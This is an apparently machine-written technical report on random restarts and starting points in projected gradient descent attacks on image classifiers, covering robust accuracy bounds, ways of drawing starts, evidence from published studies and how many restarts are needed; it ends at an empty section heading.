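# Random Restarts and Starting Points in the Search for Adversarial Examples

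## What an attack searches for and why it is restarted

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns a score, called a logit, for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. An adversarial example is an input changed within a set limit so that the classifier gets it wrong. A common limit for colour photographs lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which most viewers would not notice. Researchers search for adversarial examples using procedures called attacks, mostly to measure how well a model performs when someone tampers with its input.

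Most of these procedures start at a point near the original image and take small steps that increase the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets closer to an error. A run can end at a minor peak in the loss where the classifier is still right, so evaluators run the procedure again from a different starting point. Each complete run from a new starting point is a restart. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one classifier of handwritten digits with 40 steps per run. Its accuracy was 93.2% against a single run per image and 90.4% against twenty.

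### The allowed changes and robust accuracy

Let x be an image with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let y be its true class. The perturbation ball around x is the set of allowed changed images x′, usually all those within distance ε of x in a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line distance between the two images. An ℓ∞ ball is a box in which each pixel value can vary independently from ε below its original value to ε above it. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1 so that x′ is a valid image. Any x′ in this set that the classifier assigns to a class other than y is an adversarial example for x.

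Real attackers need not respect such limits. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the norm-bounded setting highly limited. They defend it on the ground that a model which fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. The setting also turns robustness into a definite quantity. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) gives it as an average over the N test inputs, which in slightly simplified notation is:

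robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σ min [the model classifies x′ as y], with the minimum over all x′ in the ball around x

The bracket equals 1 where the classifier is right and 0 where it is wrong, so one misclassified point anywhere in the ball makes that input's contribution 0.

An attack returns one candidate point, and the evaluator uses the bracket's value there in place of the minimum. That value cannot be lower than the minimum over all points, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust at that input, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for whole defences, in that one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

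Computing the minimum exactly is usually intractable, but it is possible for small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote the question as an optimization problem that a solver can answer with a proof, and compared the results with those of the standard gradient attack. For one digit classifier at ε = 0.1, the attack found adversarial examples for 4.11% of test images, while the exact share of non-robust images was 4.38%. For a network of the same design trained to resist changes of up to ε = 0.4, and tested at that limit, the two figures were 39.22% and 48.98%. An evaluator using only the attack would have reported a robust accuracy of about 61% for the second network, when the true figure was about 51%.

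An attack's options also depend on how much the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one that assumes full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one that assumes minimal knowledge or none, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the predictions. A white-box attacker can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has to estimate them, do without them, or compute them on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect and uses in place of the hidden one. Evaluators often assume white-box access even where real attackers would have less, because robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not vice versa.

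### Projected gradient descent

Whether the classifier is right or wrong is a poor guide for a search, because the answer is the same over large parts of the ball and gives no hint of which way to move. Attacks climb a graded loss instead. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, list the two most common ones. With z_y for the true-class logit and z_i for the others, they are:

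cross-entropy loss = −z_y + log(sum of exp(z_i) over all classes, y included)

margin loss = −z_y + (largest z_i among the wrong classes)

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, so a positive value means the classifier is wrong. Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses work about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly better in some cases.

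Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack. The name is a little misleading, since the attack goes up the loss. For an ℓ∞ ball, one step is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It contains one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. The sign function reduces each number to +1 or −1 (or 0 if the gradient is 0), so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount α, the step size. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest point of the ball, which for a box means clipping each pixel value to its interval. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Together, these two passes are called a gradient evaluation, which is a convenient unit for measuring the computation an attack uses.

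Consider a toy image with two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.40), and ε = 0.10. The first pixel may range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.30 to 0.50. There are three classes, the true one is class 0, and d₁ and d₂ stand for the changes to the two pixels. Suppose the wrong-class logits compare with the true one as follows:

z₁ − z₀ = −1.0 + 6d₁ + 2d₂

z₂ − z₀ = −1.1 − 8d₁ + 5d₂

The margin loss is the larger of these two numbers. Suppose a run has a step size of 0.06 and starts at the random point (0.53, 0.38). Class 1 is the closer rival there, at −1.0 + 0.18 − 0.04 = −0.86 against −1.44 for class 2. The gradient of the loss is therefore (6, 2), and its sign is (+1, +1). The first step goes to (0.59, 0.44), where the loss is −0.38. The second would go to (0.65, 0.50), but 0.65 is outside the first pixel's interval, so the projection clips it to 0.60 and the run arrives at (0.60, 0.50) with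 a loss of −0.20. The run has failed, because any further step pushes against the same corner and the projection undoes it.

A second run starts at (0.46, 0.41), where class 2 is the closer rival and the signs are (−1, +1).

| | Run 1: pixels | Run 1: margin loss | Run 2: pixels | Run 2: margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.53, 0.38) | −0.86 | (0.46, 0.41) | −0.73 |
| After step 1 | (0.59, 0.44) | −0.38 | (0.40, 0.47) | +0.05 |
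| After step 2 | (0.60, 0.50) | −0.20 | (0.40, 0.50) | +0.20 |

The second run reaches an adversarial example after one step. It uses the same model, image, loss and step size as the first, and differs only in its starting point.

### Why the start decides the outcome

On a concave surface, every climb leads to the same greatest height, and the surface never dips below the straight line between two of its points. The toy loss is not concave, because halfway between the two final corners, at (0.50, 0.50), it is −0.60, lower than at either corner. The dip occurs because the margin loss takes a maximum over the wrong classes. Each wrong class has its own uphill direction, and the loss follows whichever class is ahead. A run that starts where class 1 is ahead keeps climbing toward class 1, although no allowed change can make the model predict it. Gowal and colleagues give a similar one-dimensional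 example in which half of all random starts lead to the wrong end of the interval. Both examples have logits that are linear in the input, so the problem can arise without a deep network.

Many deep networks are built from units that pass a signal on when it is positive and output zero otherwise, and the slope of the loss can change wherever a unit switches between the two. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many points around the same images and found many local maxima spread widely through the ball, with the loss dipping along the lines between them.

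An adversarial example's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a run ends at that example. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, the chance that one random start succeeds is the fraction of the ball that the basins cover. This chance is the per-restart success probability p, and each input has its own. In the toy case, p is about 46% if the runs are long enough, although adversarial examples fill only slightly more than 1% of the box. Climbing from a random point is therefore far more likely to find an adversarial example than only testing that point. The unchanged image lies on the wrong side of the valley, so a run from there would fail every time.

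Tjeng and colleagues also looked at which images a single random start misses. PGD was very successful when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply when that example was almost ε away, near the edge of the ball. Their explanation is that less of the ball probably lies inside any basin when the nearest adversarial example is far away.

More starts help when the loss surface has several peaks, but they help much less when the gradient is useless. In gradient masking, a defence makes gradients unhelpful to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how this can arise with the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives the true class a probability of almost 1, the gradient is almost 0 and computer arithmetic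 may round it to exactly 0. PGD then stays where it started. In one published defence for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, nearly every entry of the gradient had been rounded to 0. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predictions, was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

A very rough loss surface is another form of masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence with random preprocessing whose loss was so spiky that plain gradient search was unlikely to succeed. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother, but a significant local optimum remained.

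Adversarial training instead trains the model on adversarial examples generated as it learns, so that it learns to classify them correctly. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They believed that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on them. Mądry and colleagues used one random start per image in each pass over the data, since the next pass would draw a new one.

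### The restart loop

An evaluation with restarts wraps the PGD update in two loops:

```
for each test input x with true class y:
    broken = (model misclassifies x)
    repeat R times, unless broken:
        x' = new starting point in the ball around x
        repeat K times, unless broken:
            x' = project(x' + α · sign(gradient of loss at x'))
            if model misclassifies x':
                broken = true; keep x'

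robust accuracy = share of inputs with broken = false
```

Each run usually starts from a random point. An input counts as robust only if all R runs fail. SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for a software library of attacks, combines three runs by this rule. In its demonstration, the first run already reduces accuracy on 20 test images to zero, so the other two cannot lower it further. Restarts can change the result only for inputs on which some runs fail.

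Averaging accuracy over the runs instead measures how the model fares, on average, against one run from a random start. For example, if three runs on the same ten images break images 1 to 4, 3 to 6 and 5 to 8 respectively, accuracy is 60% in each run and 60% on average. But eight of the ten images have a known adversarial example, so the measured robust accuracy is 20%. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take the worst result for each example before averaging over examples.

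Recent papers still differ in how they combine results from several runs. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports attack success averaged over several runs in its main text. Rerunning the attacks with three random starts per input raised success rates on all the datasets but did not change the comparison between the two kinds of model. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which studies agents that must reach their goals without colliding, notes that a single random start can underestimate the worst case, and reports the agents' minimum success rate across five restarts. Taking the minimum over whole runs is stricter than averaging, but it can still miss most of the damage. In the ten-image example, it would again give 60%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses the per-input rule, keeping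 the worst case for each example, with 20 steps and three random starts.

K × R means K steps per run and R restarts, so the evaluation just described is 20 × 3. An attack takes about K times R gradient evaluations per input, here 60, or fewer if it stops at the first success. Published labels do not always follow this convention. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) applies the restarts separately to each of two step sizes, so its "PGD-10 × 5" means ten runs of ten steps plus a one-step attack. This takes about 100 gradient evaluations per input, rather than the 50 expected under the usual convention.

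## Uniform random starts and where their runs end

Each run in the restart loop begins at a new point in the perturbation ball, and attacks differ in how they choose it. *Rethinking Classifier and Adversarial Attack* (2022) sorts common attacks by their starting points. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes several smaller steps, both start at the unchanged image. PGD starts at a random point nearby. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, does the same when it restarts. Starting at the unchanged image makes results easy to reproduce, but a second run would repeat the first. Restarts therefore need some source of variation, and random noise is the simplest.

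### Ways of drawing a start

For an ℓ∞ ball, the usual rule changes each pixel value by a separate random amount, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* follows this rule and then clips the result to the valid range from 0 to 1. A black pixel has the value 0, so clipping cancels every negative change, and half of all starts leave that pixel unchanged. Images in MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, are mostly black, so their clipped starts lie closer to the original image than they would if the attack drew each pixel value uniformly from its allowed interval.

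An ℓ2 ball requires a different sampling method, because independent uniform noise on each pixel fills a box. A common method draws a vector of Gaussian noise, rescales it to length 1 to get a random direction, and multiplies it by ε · U^(1/d), where U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and d is the number of pixel values. The exponent is 1/d because the share of the ball's volume within distance r of the centre is (r/ε)^d.

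A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. Less than a trillionth of the ℓ2 ball lies within 0.99ε of the image, and half of all uniform draws land more than 0.9997ε away. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* uses random starts inside an ℓ2 ball for all its runs except the one-step attack. If those draws are uniform and d is large, the runs effectively start on the ball's surface. An evaluator who wants starts at all distances has to draw the radius separately.

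A start can also be a random corner of the box, where every pixel value changes by the same amount, up or down. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) introduced a one-step attack that begins this way. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks, gives the starting point as:

x′ = x + α · sign(Gaussian noise)

The attack then takes a gradient step of size ε − α. In the library's example, ε is 8/255 and α is half of that, so the start is a corner of a box half as wide as the allowed one. If the gradient had the same signs everywhere in the ball, then after one gradient step a pixel value would end ε away in the useful direction if the random move agreed with the gradient, or back at its original value if it didn't. On average, the attack would gain half as much as FGSM.

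In the experiments of *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, however, the random step made the attack stronger on every model, including those without adversarial training. The gradient at the unchanged image must have been a poor guide to the rest of the ball. Models trained on one-step adversarial examples were a special case because they had learned to make that gradient less informative, so they looked robust to attacks that relied on it.

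Random starts are also used in training, where they can have an effect that has little to do with exploration. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proved that, in training on one-step adversarial examples, a uniform random start reduces the expected size of the final change, because some pixel values start on the side opposite to the step's direction and never reach the limit. With a step of 1.25ε, which earlier work had recommended, the typical change per pixel value is about 0.89ε, compared with a full ε for FGSM. The paper attributes the benefit of the random start to this smaller change, because the one-step attack treats the loss as linear, and that approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Attacks with more steps mostly lose the effect, since the later steps can carry each pixel value to its limit.

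Gaussian noise can also be much smaller than ε. TRADES, an adversarial training method, starts its attack at the image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about 3% of ε when ε is 8/255. The attack is designed to increase the difference between the model's outputs at the changed and unchanged images. That difference has its minimum at the unchanged image, so the gradient there is zero and a run starting there would not move. Adding the noise lets the run move, but the starting points cover almost none of the ball.

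FAB chooses its starts using the results of earlier runs. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it to find the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The first run starts at the unchanged image and is not random. Each later run starts at a random point whose distance from the image is half the size of the smallest adversarial change found so far, or half of ε if that is smaller or if no run has succeeded. For example, if ε is 8/255 and the first run finds an adversarial change of size 6/255, the second run starts at distance 3/255. If the second run finds one of size 4/255, the third starts at 2/255. Starting closer after each improvement suits FAB's search for smaller changes. PGD doesn't need to distinguish between larger and smaller changes, since any misclassified point in the ball counts as a success.

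### How little noise moves the output

These starts can be far apart in pixel space. Two uniform draws for a CIFAR-10 image typically differ by about 0.8ε in each pixel value and point in nearly perpendicular directions from the image. But the attack depends on how much the starts change the logits, and a short calculation suggests that this change is very small.

Take the difference between a wrong-class logit and the true-class logit, and let g be its gradient with respect to the pixels. If the model is roughly linear inside the ball, a change δ shifts the difference by g · δ, the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its pixel value. A uniform random change between −ε and ε has a variance of ε²/3. The changes are independent, so their contributions mostly cancel, and the total shift has an average of zero and a standard deviation of:

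noise: ε · ‖g‖₂ / √3

Here ‖g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The best change moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient entry, so nothing cancels:

best change: ε · ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The ratio of noise to best change is ‖g‖₂ / (√3 · ‖g‖₁), and ε drops out. If the entries of g are distributed like Gaussian noise, ‖g‖₂ is close to σ√d and ‖g‖₁ is close to σd√(2/π), where σ is their standard deviation. The ratio becomes √(π/2) / √(3d). For d = 3,072 this is 1.253/96, or about 1.3%.

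The 1.3% is this report's own calculation, not a published measurement, and it assumes both linearity and a Gaussian-like gradient. Suppose the margin loss at the image is −1 and the best change within the ball would raise it by 2, to +1, which is more than enough for an adversarial example. Uniform noise then shifts the loss with a standard deviation of 0.026, so about 95% of starts have a loss between −1.05 and −0.95.

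The figures for the other starts follow from the same reasoning and assume 3,072 pixel values and a Gaussian-like gradient. The ℓ2 row compares noise with the best change inside the ℓ2 ball.

| Start | Typical change per pixel value | Typical shift as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged image | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise of 0.001, with ε = 8/255 | 0.03ε | 0.07% |
| FAB restart at distance ε/2 in the ℓ∞ norm | 0.29ε | 0.7% |
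| Random corner of a half-width box | 0.50ε | 1.1% |
| Uniform noise on each pixel value | 0.58ε | 1.3% |
| Random corner of the full box | ε | 2.3% |
| Uniform point in an ℓ2 ball | 0.018ε | 1.8% |

A corner start moves the logits nearly twice as far as uniform noise, but the shift is still tiny. Noise has even less effect on larger images. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), the figure for uniform noise falls to about 0.19%. It was about 42% for class 2 in the two-pixel toy image, which is why the start could affect the result so much there.

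Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved a closely related result for linear classifiers. The amount of uniform ℓ∞ noise needed to alter the prediction with a fixed probability is larger than the smallest change that alters it by a factor of ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, up to constants that depend on the chosen probability. When the gradient points in a random direction, this ratio approaches 0.8√d, or about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, is nearly flat close to the image. Their experiments on deep image classifiers agreed well with the predictions.

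The factor shrinks if only a few pixels matter. Franceschi and colleagues point out that if a classifier depends on a single pixel value, the problem becomes one-dimensional, and noise is about as effective as a chosen change. A real gradient lies between this extreme and an even spread over all pixels, so 1.3% is only a typical order of magnitude.

Noise alone can still fool a fragile model if ε is large. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with seven search methods that begin from 500 random perturbations in the ℓ∞ ball. In the runs without a penalty on the size of the change, every success came at the first count they recorded, so the random perturbations had probably fooled the classifier before any search took place. At most 2.6% of the attacks succeeded at ε = 0.01, but the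 best method reached 28.57% at ε = 0.1, about three times the common limit of 8/255.

These figures are compatible with the theory. If a well-chosen change of 0.002 is enough to fool an undefended classifier, noise would have to be 44 times larger, or around 0.09, to do the same. Fooling a model that resists every change of up to 8/255, or nearly that, would take far more noise, and evaluators mostly use restarts on such models.

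The calculation also shows that a random start is less able to correct for a misleading rival class when the image has many pixel values. In the toy example, class 1 was ahead of class 2 by 0.1 at the unchanged image, and the best change within the box could shift that gap by 1.7. A random start often put class 2 ahead, which is where the adversarial examples were. If the image had 3,072 pixel values and the gap and best shift stayed the same, the random noise would move the gap with a standard deviation of only 0.022. Putting class 2 ahead would then take a shift of more than four standard deviations, so nearly every run would begin by climbing toward class 1, however many restarts were used.

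*Rethinking Classifier and Adversarial Attack* calls random starting points near the image obviously suboptimal, and one reason to agree is that they shift the logits only slightly. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) also found that the outputs of uniform starts were close together on a robust CIFAR-10 model, with a mean distance of 0.38, compared with 6.41 for starts chosen to spread the outputs.

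### Whether different starts lead to different ends

If the model were exactly linear inside the L∞ ball, the gradient would have the same signs everywhere and every PGD run would end at the same corner. Each pixel starts at most 2ε from its value at that corner, so a run with step size α would get there in at most 2ε/α steps, rounded up. Only pixels with a zero gradient would keep their starting noise. Restarts can produce different results only if the gradient's signs vary within the ball.

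The results of different random starts sometimes vary too little. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) compares how neural networks represent small changes to an image, which required 50 different perturbed versions of each image. The researchers first tried PGD with 64 steps, but it frequently returned the same perturbation several times, especially on adversarially trained networks. They switched to a single gradient step from a random start, which is too short to erase the starting noise, and checked that all 50 results were different. In their accuracy tests on ImageNet models, multiple random starts generally had no significant effect. They give no counts for the repeated perturbations, so we can't tell how common these were, but near-linearity would predict them.

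*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) proposes another reason why different runs end in the same place. If the peak a run is climbing lies outside the ball, each step goes outside and the projection brings it back to almost the same point. The paper reports that PGD-type updates tend to move toward the same local optimum and that their successive points lie close together. Its own attack, ACG, also uses the direction of earlier steps to choose the next one. Five ACG runs of 100 steps from random starts succeeded about as often as one run of 500 steps without randomness. The authors conclude that the variety in ACG's search comes from its update rule and not from its starting points.

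Mądry and colleagues had described the ball very differently in 2017. Their study is the main source for the view that PGD finds nearly everything a gradient-based attack can find. For five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, they started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ ball and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. They tested both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 for MNIST, almost a third of the full pixel range, and by up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

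The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Distance alone is weak evidence of separate peaks, because pixels that don't affect the loss keep their starting noise, so two runs could make the same useful changes and still end far apart. But in that case the loss would stay level along the straight line between the end points, and it dipped, as already described. Even in the dip, the loss remained well above its value at a random point. Some of the successful changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, which could not happen in a linear model.

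The end points were much more alike in loss. In plots of 20 runs per image, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a small number of steps, and the runs were clustered, especially on CIFAR-10. Over the full 100,000 runs, the final losses for each image were tightly concentrated, and no run ended with an unusually high loss. Adversarial training greatly lowered the final losses but left them just as concentrated.

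From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, which use only the gradient of the loss. They proposed that other first-order attacks will not find significantly better maxima than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand them as well. They compared the idea with cryptography, which secures systems only against attackers with limited computing power. Networks trained against PGD also resisted various other attacks in their experiments. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but claimed that these would be hard to find by following gradients, even with many restarts.

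The repeated perturbations and the distant maxima are hard to compare directly because they come from different networks and datasets. A change of 0.3 on MNIST also gives the gradient far more room to change sign than the limits common on ImageNet, where the adversarially trained network in the 2021 work had been trained at 4/255. Mądry and colleagues did not give the distances separately for each dataset. In both results, another random start usually ends at about the same loss as the last one, whether or not it ends in the same place.

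### Inputs that fall only from a good start

A year later, a similar experiment on a different kind of model found images for which the starting point mattered a great deal. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) studied defences that add a penalty on the logits during training. One of them, clean logit pairing, penalizes differences between the logits of randomly paired training images. It takes little compute because, unlike adversarial training, it does not run an attack during training.

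The team trained an MNIST classifier this way and attacked individual test images from 10,000 random starts each, again with a limit of 0.3. They then plotted a histogram of the final cross-entropy losses for each image. For some images, a run reached a high loss only from a good starting point, and most runs did not have one. Plots of the loss around test images, drawn along two random directions, showed many local maxima. A stronger attack with many restarts found adversarial examples that weaker attacks had missed, and the model's apparent robustness largely disappeared.

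Each histogram has a vertical line at −ln(0.1), or about 2.30. An attack has certainly succeeded if its loss is to the right of that line. A cross-entropy loss of 2.30 means the model gives the true class a probability of 0.1, which leaves 0.9 for the other nine classes. At any higher loss, at least one of them must have a higher probability than the true class.

A loss to the left of the line can come from either a correct or an incorrect classification. If the true class has a probability of 0.35, the loss is 1.05. The image is misclassified if one rival has 0.40, but the model is still right if the nine rivals share the remaining 0.65 evenly. The classifier is certain to be right only when the loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, because the true class then has more than half of the probability. The share of runs to the right of the line is therefore a lower bound on the per-restart success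 probability, and the true value could be much higher. A histogram of the margin loss would have shown the exact share of successful runs, since every positive value is a misclassification.

The two studies tested networks trained in different ways, so their results can both be right even though they seem to contradict each other. Mądry and colleagues used ordinary training and adversarial training, while Mosbach and colleagues drew their histograms for a model trained with clean logit pairing, which is a case of gradient masking. The evidence for the conjecture about PGD also came from networks on which PGD worked well, so it gives the conjecture little support where a defence makes PGD work badly.

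Smaller differences in training also change how many starts succeed. Tjeng and colleagues compared four MNIST networks that shared a design and training method but were trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Even when the nearest adversarial example was equally far from the image, a single random start succeeded less often on networks trained against larger attacks. They warned that this suggests a way to build networks that only appear robust, by training them so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie near the edge of the ball, where PGD tends to miss them.

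Both sets of histograms also cover very few images. Mosbach and colleagues show four cases chosen as typical, plus the first 16 images of the test set. Mądry and colleagues show five images per dataset, which is too few to rule out exceptions. The accuracy of their own adversarially trained MNIST network fell by 2.8 percentage points when they went from one run per image to twenty, so about 28 images in 1,000 survived the first run but not all of the others. Five images drawn at random would include at least one such image only about 13% of the time. An evaluator could look at five narrow histograms and reasonably conclude that restarts don't matter, even though they change the result for hundreds of images in a test set of 10,000.

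The drop in that network's accuracy is also consistent with the narrow histograms, because even a narrow range of losses can straddle the threshold for misclassification. Suppose an image has only one serious rival class, and 100,000 runs all end with a loss between 0.66 and 0.74. On most scales the histogram would be a single spike. But the classification changes at 0.69, where the probability of the true class falls below one half, so runs that end below 0.69 fail and those that end above it succeed. Every run would fail if the spike lay at 0.3 and succeed if it lay at 3. Restarts matter for images whose spike straddles the threshold, and narrow spikes make such images rarer but don't rule them out.

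Similar losses don't imply similar numbers of misclassified images. The recent paper *Geometry Is Not Robustness* trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and recorded the loss at each step of a PGD run. Its adversarially trained models had similar average loss curves but substantially different robust accuracies. This comparison is between models, not between restarts on one image, but the lesson also applies to restarts.

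So the concentration that Mądry and colleagues found is compatible with a modest benefit from restarts on adversarially trained networks. It cannot explain the histograms of Mosbach and colleagues, where the start determined whether a run reached a high loss at all. Explaining those requires a rougher loss surface, which the training method had produced.

### Many seeds in a black-box search

Zarzecki and Arabas recently used repeated runs to argue that black-box attacks also face many local optima. They wanted to show that finding adversarial examples is a useful test problem for general-purpose optimization methods, so they needed evidence that a simple local search is not enough. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier and an ImageNet classifier, using only the probabilities the models returned.

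Their local search starts from the unmodified image. At each step it picks one pixel value at random, raises it slightly, and keeps the change if the cross-entropy loss minus a penalty on the size of the perturbation does not fall. Once the classifier makes a mistake, the search goes through the altered pixel values one by one and reduces each as far as it can while the image remains misclassified. A different random seed changes the order in which the search tries the pixels, but not the starting point.

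The paper is inconsistent about the number of runs. The main text gives 1,000 seeds per image. The caption for maps of the altered pixels in two CIFAR-10 images gives 100 runs, and the caption for the spread of objective values mentions both 1,000 runs and 100 seeds. The safest reading is that each image had at least 100 runs. In the two mapped images, some regions stayed almost untouched in every run, while others changed in only some runs. The final objective values also differed between runs for many images.

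Zarzecki and Arabas's search would produce varied results even on a surface without separate peaks, so this variety is not proof of many local optima, as they take it to be. In a linear classifier where every pixel value has the same influence, raising any 300 of the 3,072 values by one step might be enough to cause a mistake. Each seed would then pick a different 300, and the second phase could barely shrink any of these perturbations, because the mistake depends on all 300 changes together. The runs would end with very different perturbations, although the loss rises steadily in a single direction and the smallest change that fools the classifier is unique. If some pixel values had more influence than others, the quality of the results would vary too. The search stops where the prediction first changes, which need not be near a peak of the loss.

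The experiment shows that many different changes can fool the same classifier on the same image, but it provides little evidence about PGD. A PGD run moves all pixel values at once in the direction of the gradient, and it may darken them as well as brighten them. PGD runs also usually differ in their starting points, whereas this search always starts from the same point. To learn how often a new start would succeed after a failed PGD run, an evaluator has to run PGD from many starts and count the successes for each image.

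## How many restarts are needed to find an adversarial example

Take an image that a single PGD run from a random start breaks with probability p. If the starts are independent, the chance that all R runs fail is (1 − p)^R, and the chance of at least one success is:

P(success within R restarts) = 1 − (1 − p)^R

If each run has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent runs succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated attacks on language models and puts the chance at about 60% after 90 tries. The paper adds that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks. FAB is one such attack, since the starting distance of each restart depends on the best result so far.

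To be 95% sure of a success, an evaluator sets (1 − p)^R equal to 0.05 and solves for R:

R = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so R is about 3/p.

| Per-restart success probability p | Restarts for 95% confidence | Restarts for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

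Nobody knows p beforehand. De Amorim describes the same problem in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026). Users of k-means++, a method for grouping data, restart it to escape poor local optima. One existing rule for when to stop uses the formula above, but the user has to supply the smallest p worth detecting. For an attack, 299 restarts have at least a 95% chance of breaking an image on which one start in 100 works. If only one start in 10,000 works, the same 299 restarts will succeed about 3% of the time.

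*chisao* (2026), which describes an optimizer for functions with many peaks, uses the size of the smallest basin of attraction to bound the number of uniform random starts needed to find every peak. An attack needs to find only one adversarial example, which is much easier. If ten adversarial peaks each have a basin covering 1% of the ball, each restart has a probability p of 10% of finding one, and 29 restarts are enough for 95% confidence. Finding all ten with the same confidence would take up to 530 restarts by the paper's bound.

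### The one-dimensional example

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the formula with a classifier that has one input value and three classes, where class 0 is the true one. Let δ be the change to the input, measured in units of ε, so that it lies between −1 and 1. The following numbers reproduce the shape of their example:

z₁ − z₀ = −1 + 0.8δ

z₂ − z₀ = −1 − 1.5δ

The margin loss is the larger of the two. If a run starts to the right of zero, class 1 has the larger value and the run climbs to δ = 1, where the loss is −0.2 and the classifier is still correct. If it starts to the left, it climbs to δ = −1, where the loss is +0.5 and the classifier predicts class 2. A random start succeeds half the time, so the probability that at least one of two starts succeeds is 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

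In the harder variant, class 2 leads only near the left end of the interval, and two restarts succeed just 25% of the time. Solving 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.25 gives p ≈ 0.134, so a start must land in the leftmost 13.4% of the interval to succeed. An evaluator would need 21 restarts for a 95% chance of success. An attack that targets each wrong class in turn solves both versions without relying on a lucky start.

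Gowal and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a million random linear classifiers. With three classes and two restarts, PGD found an adversarial example for 96.16% of the inputs that had one. It always succeeded when the classifier could be pushed into either wrong class, because both directions led to an error. When only one wrong class was within reach, the success rate fell to 92.39%. With more classes, PGD also did worse when fewer wrong classes were within reach. Good classifiers tend to have few wrong classes within reach, so restarts may become less effective as models become more robust.

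The odds can be far worse for a real image. In the earlier calculation with 3,072 pixel values, a random start had to shift the gap between two rival classes by more than four standard deviations to put the right one ahead. That happens about once in 300,000 starts, so a 95% chance of getting at least one such start would take nearly a million restarts. The calculation assumes a linear model. On a curved loss surface, a run can have other chances to change direction.

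### From one image to a test set

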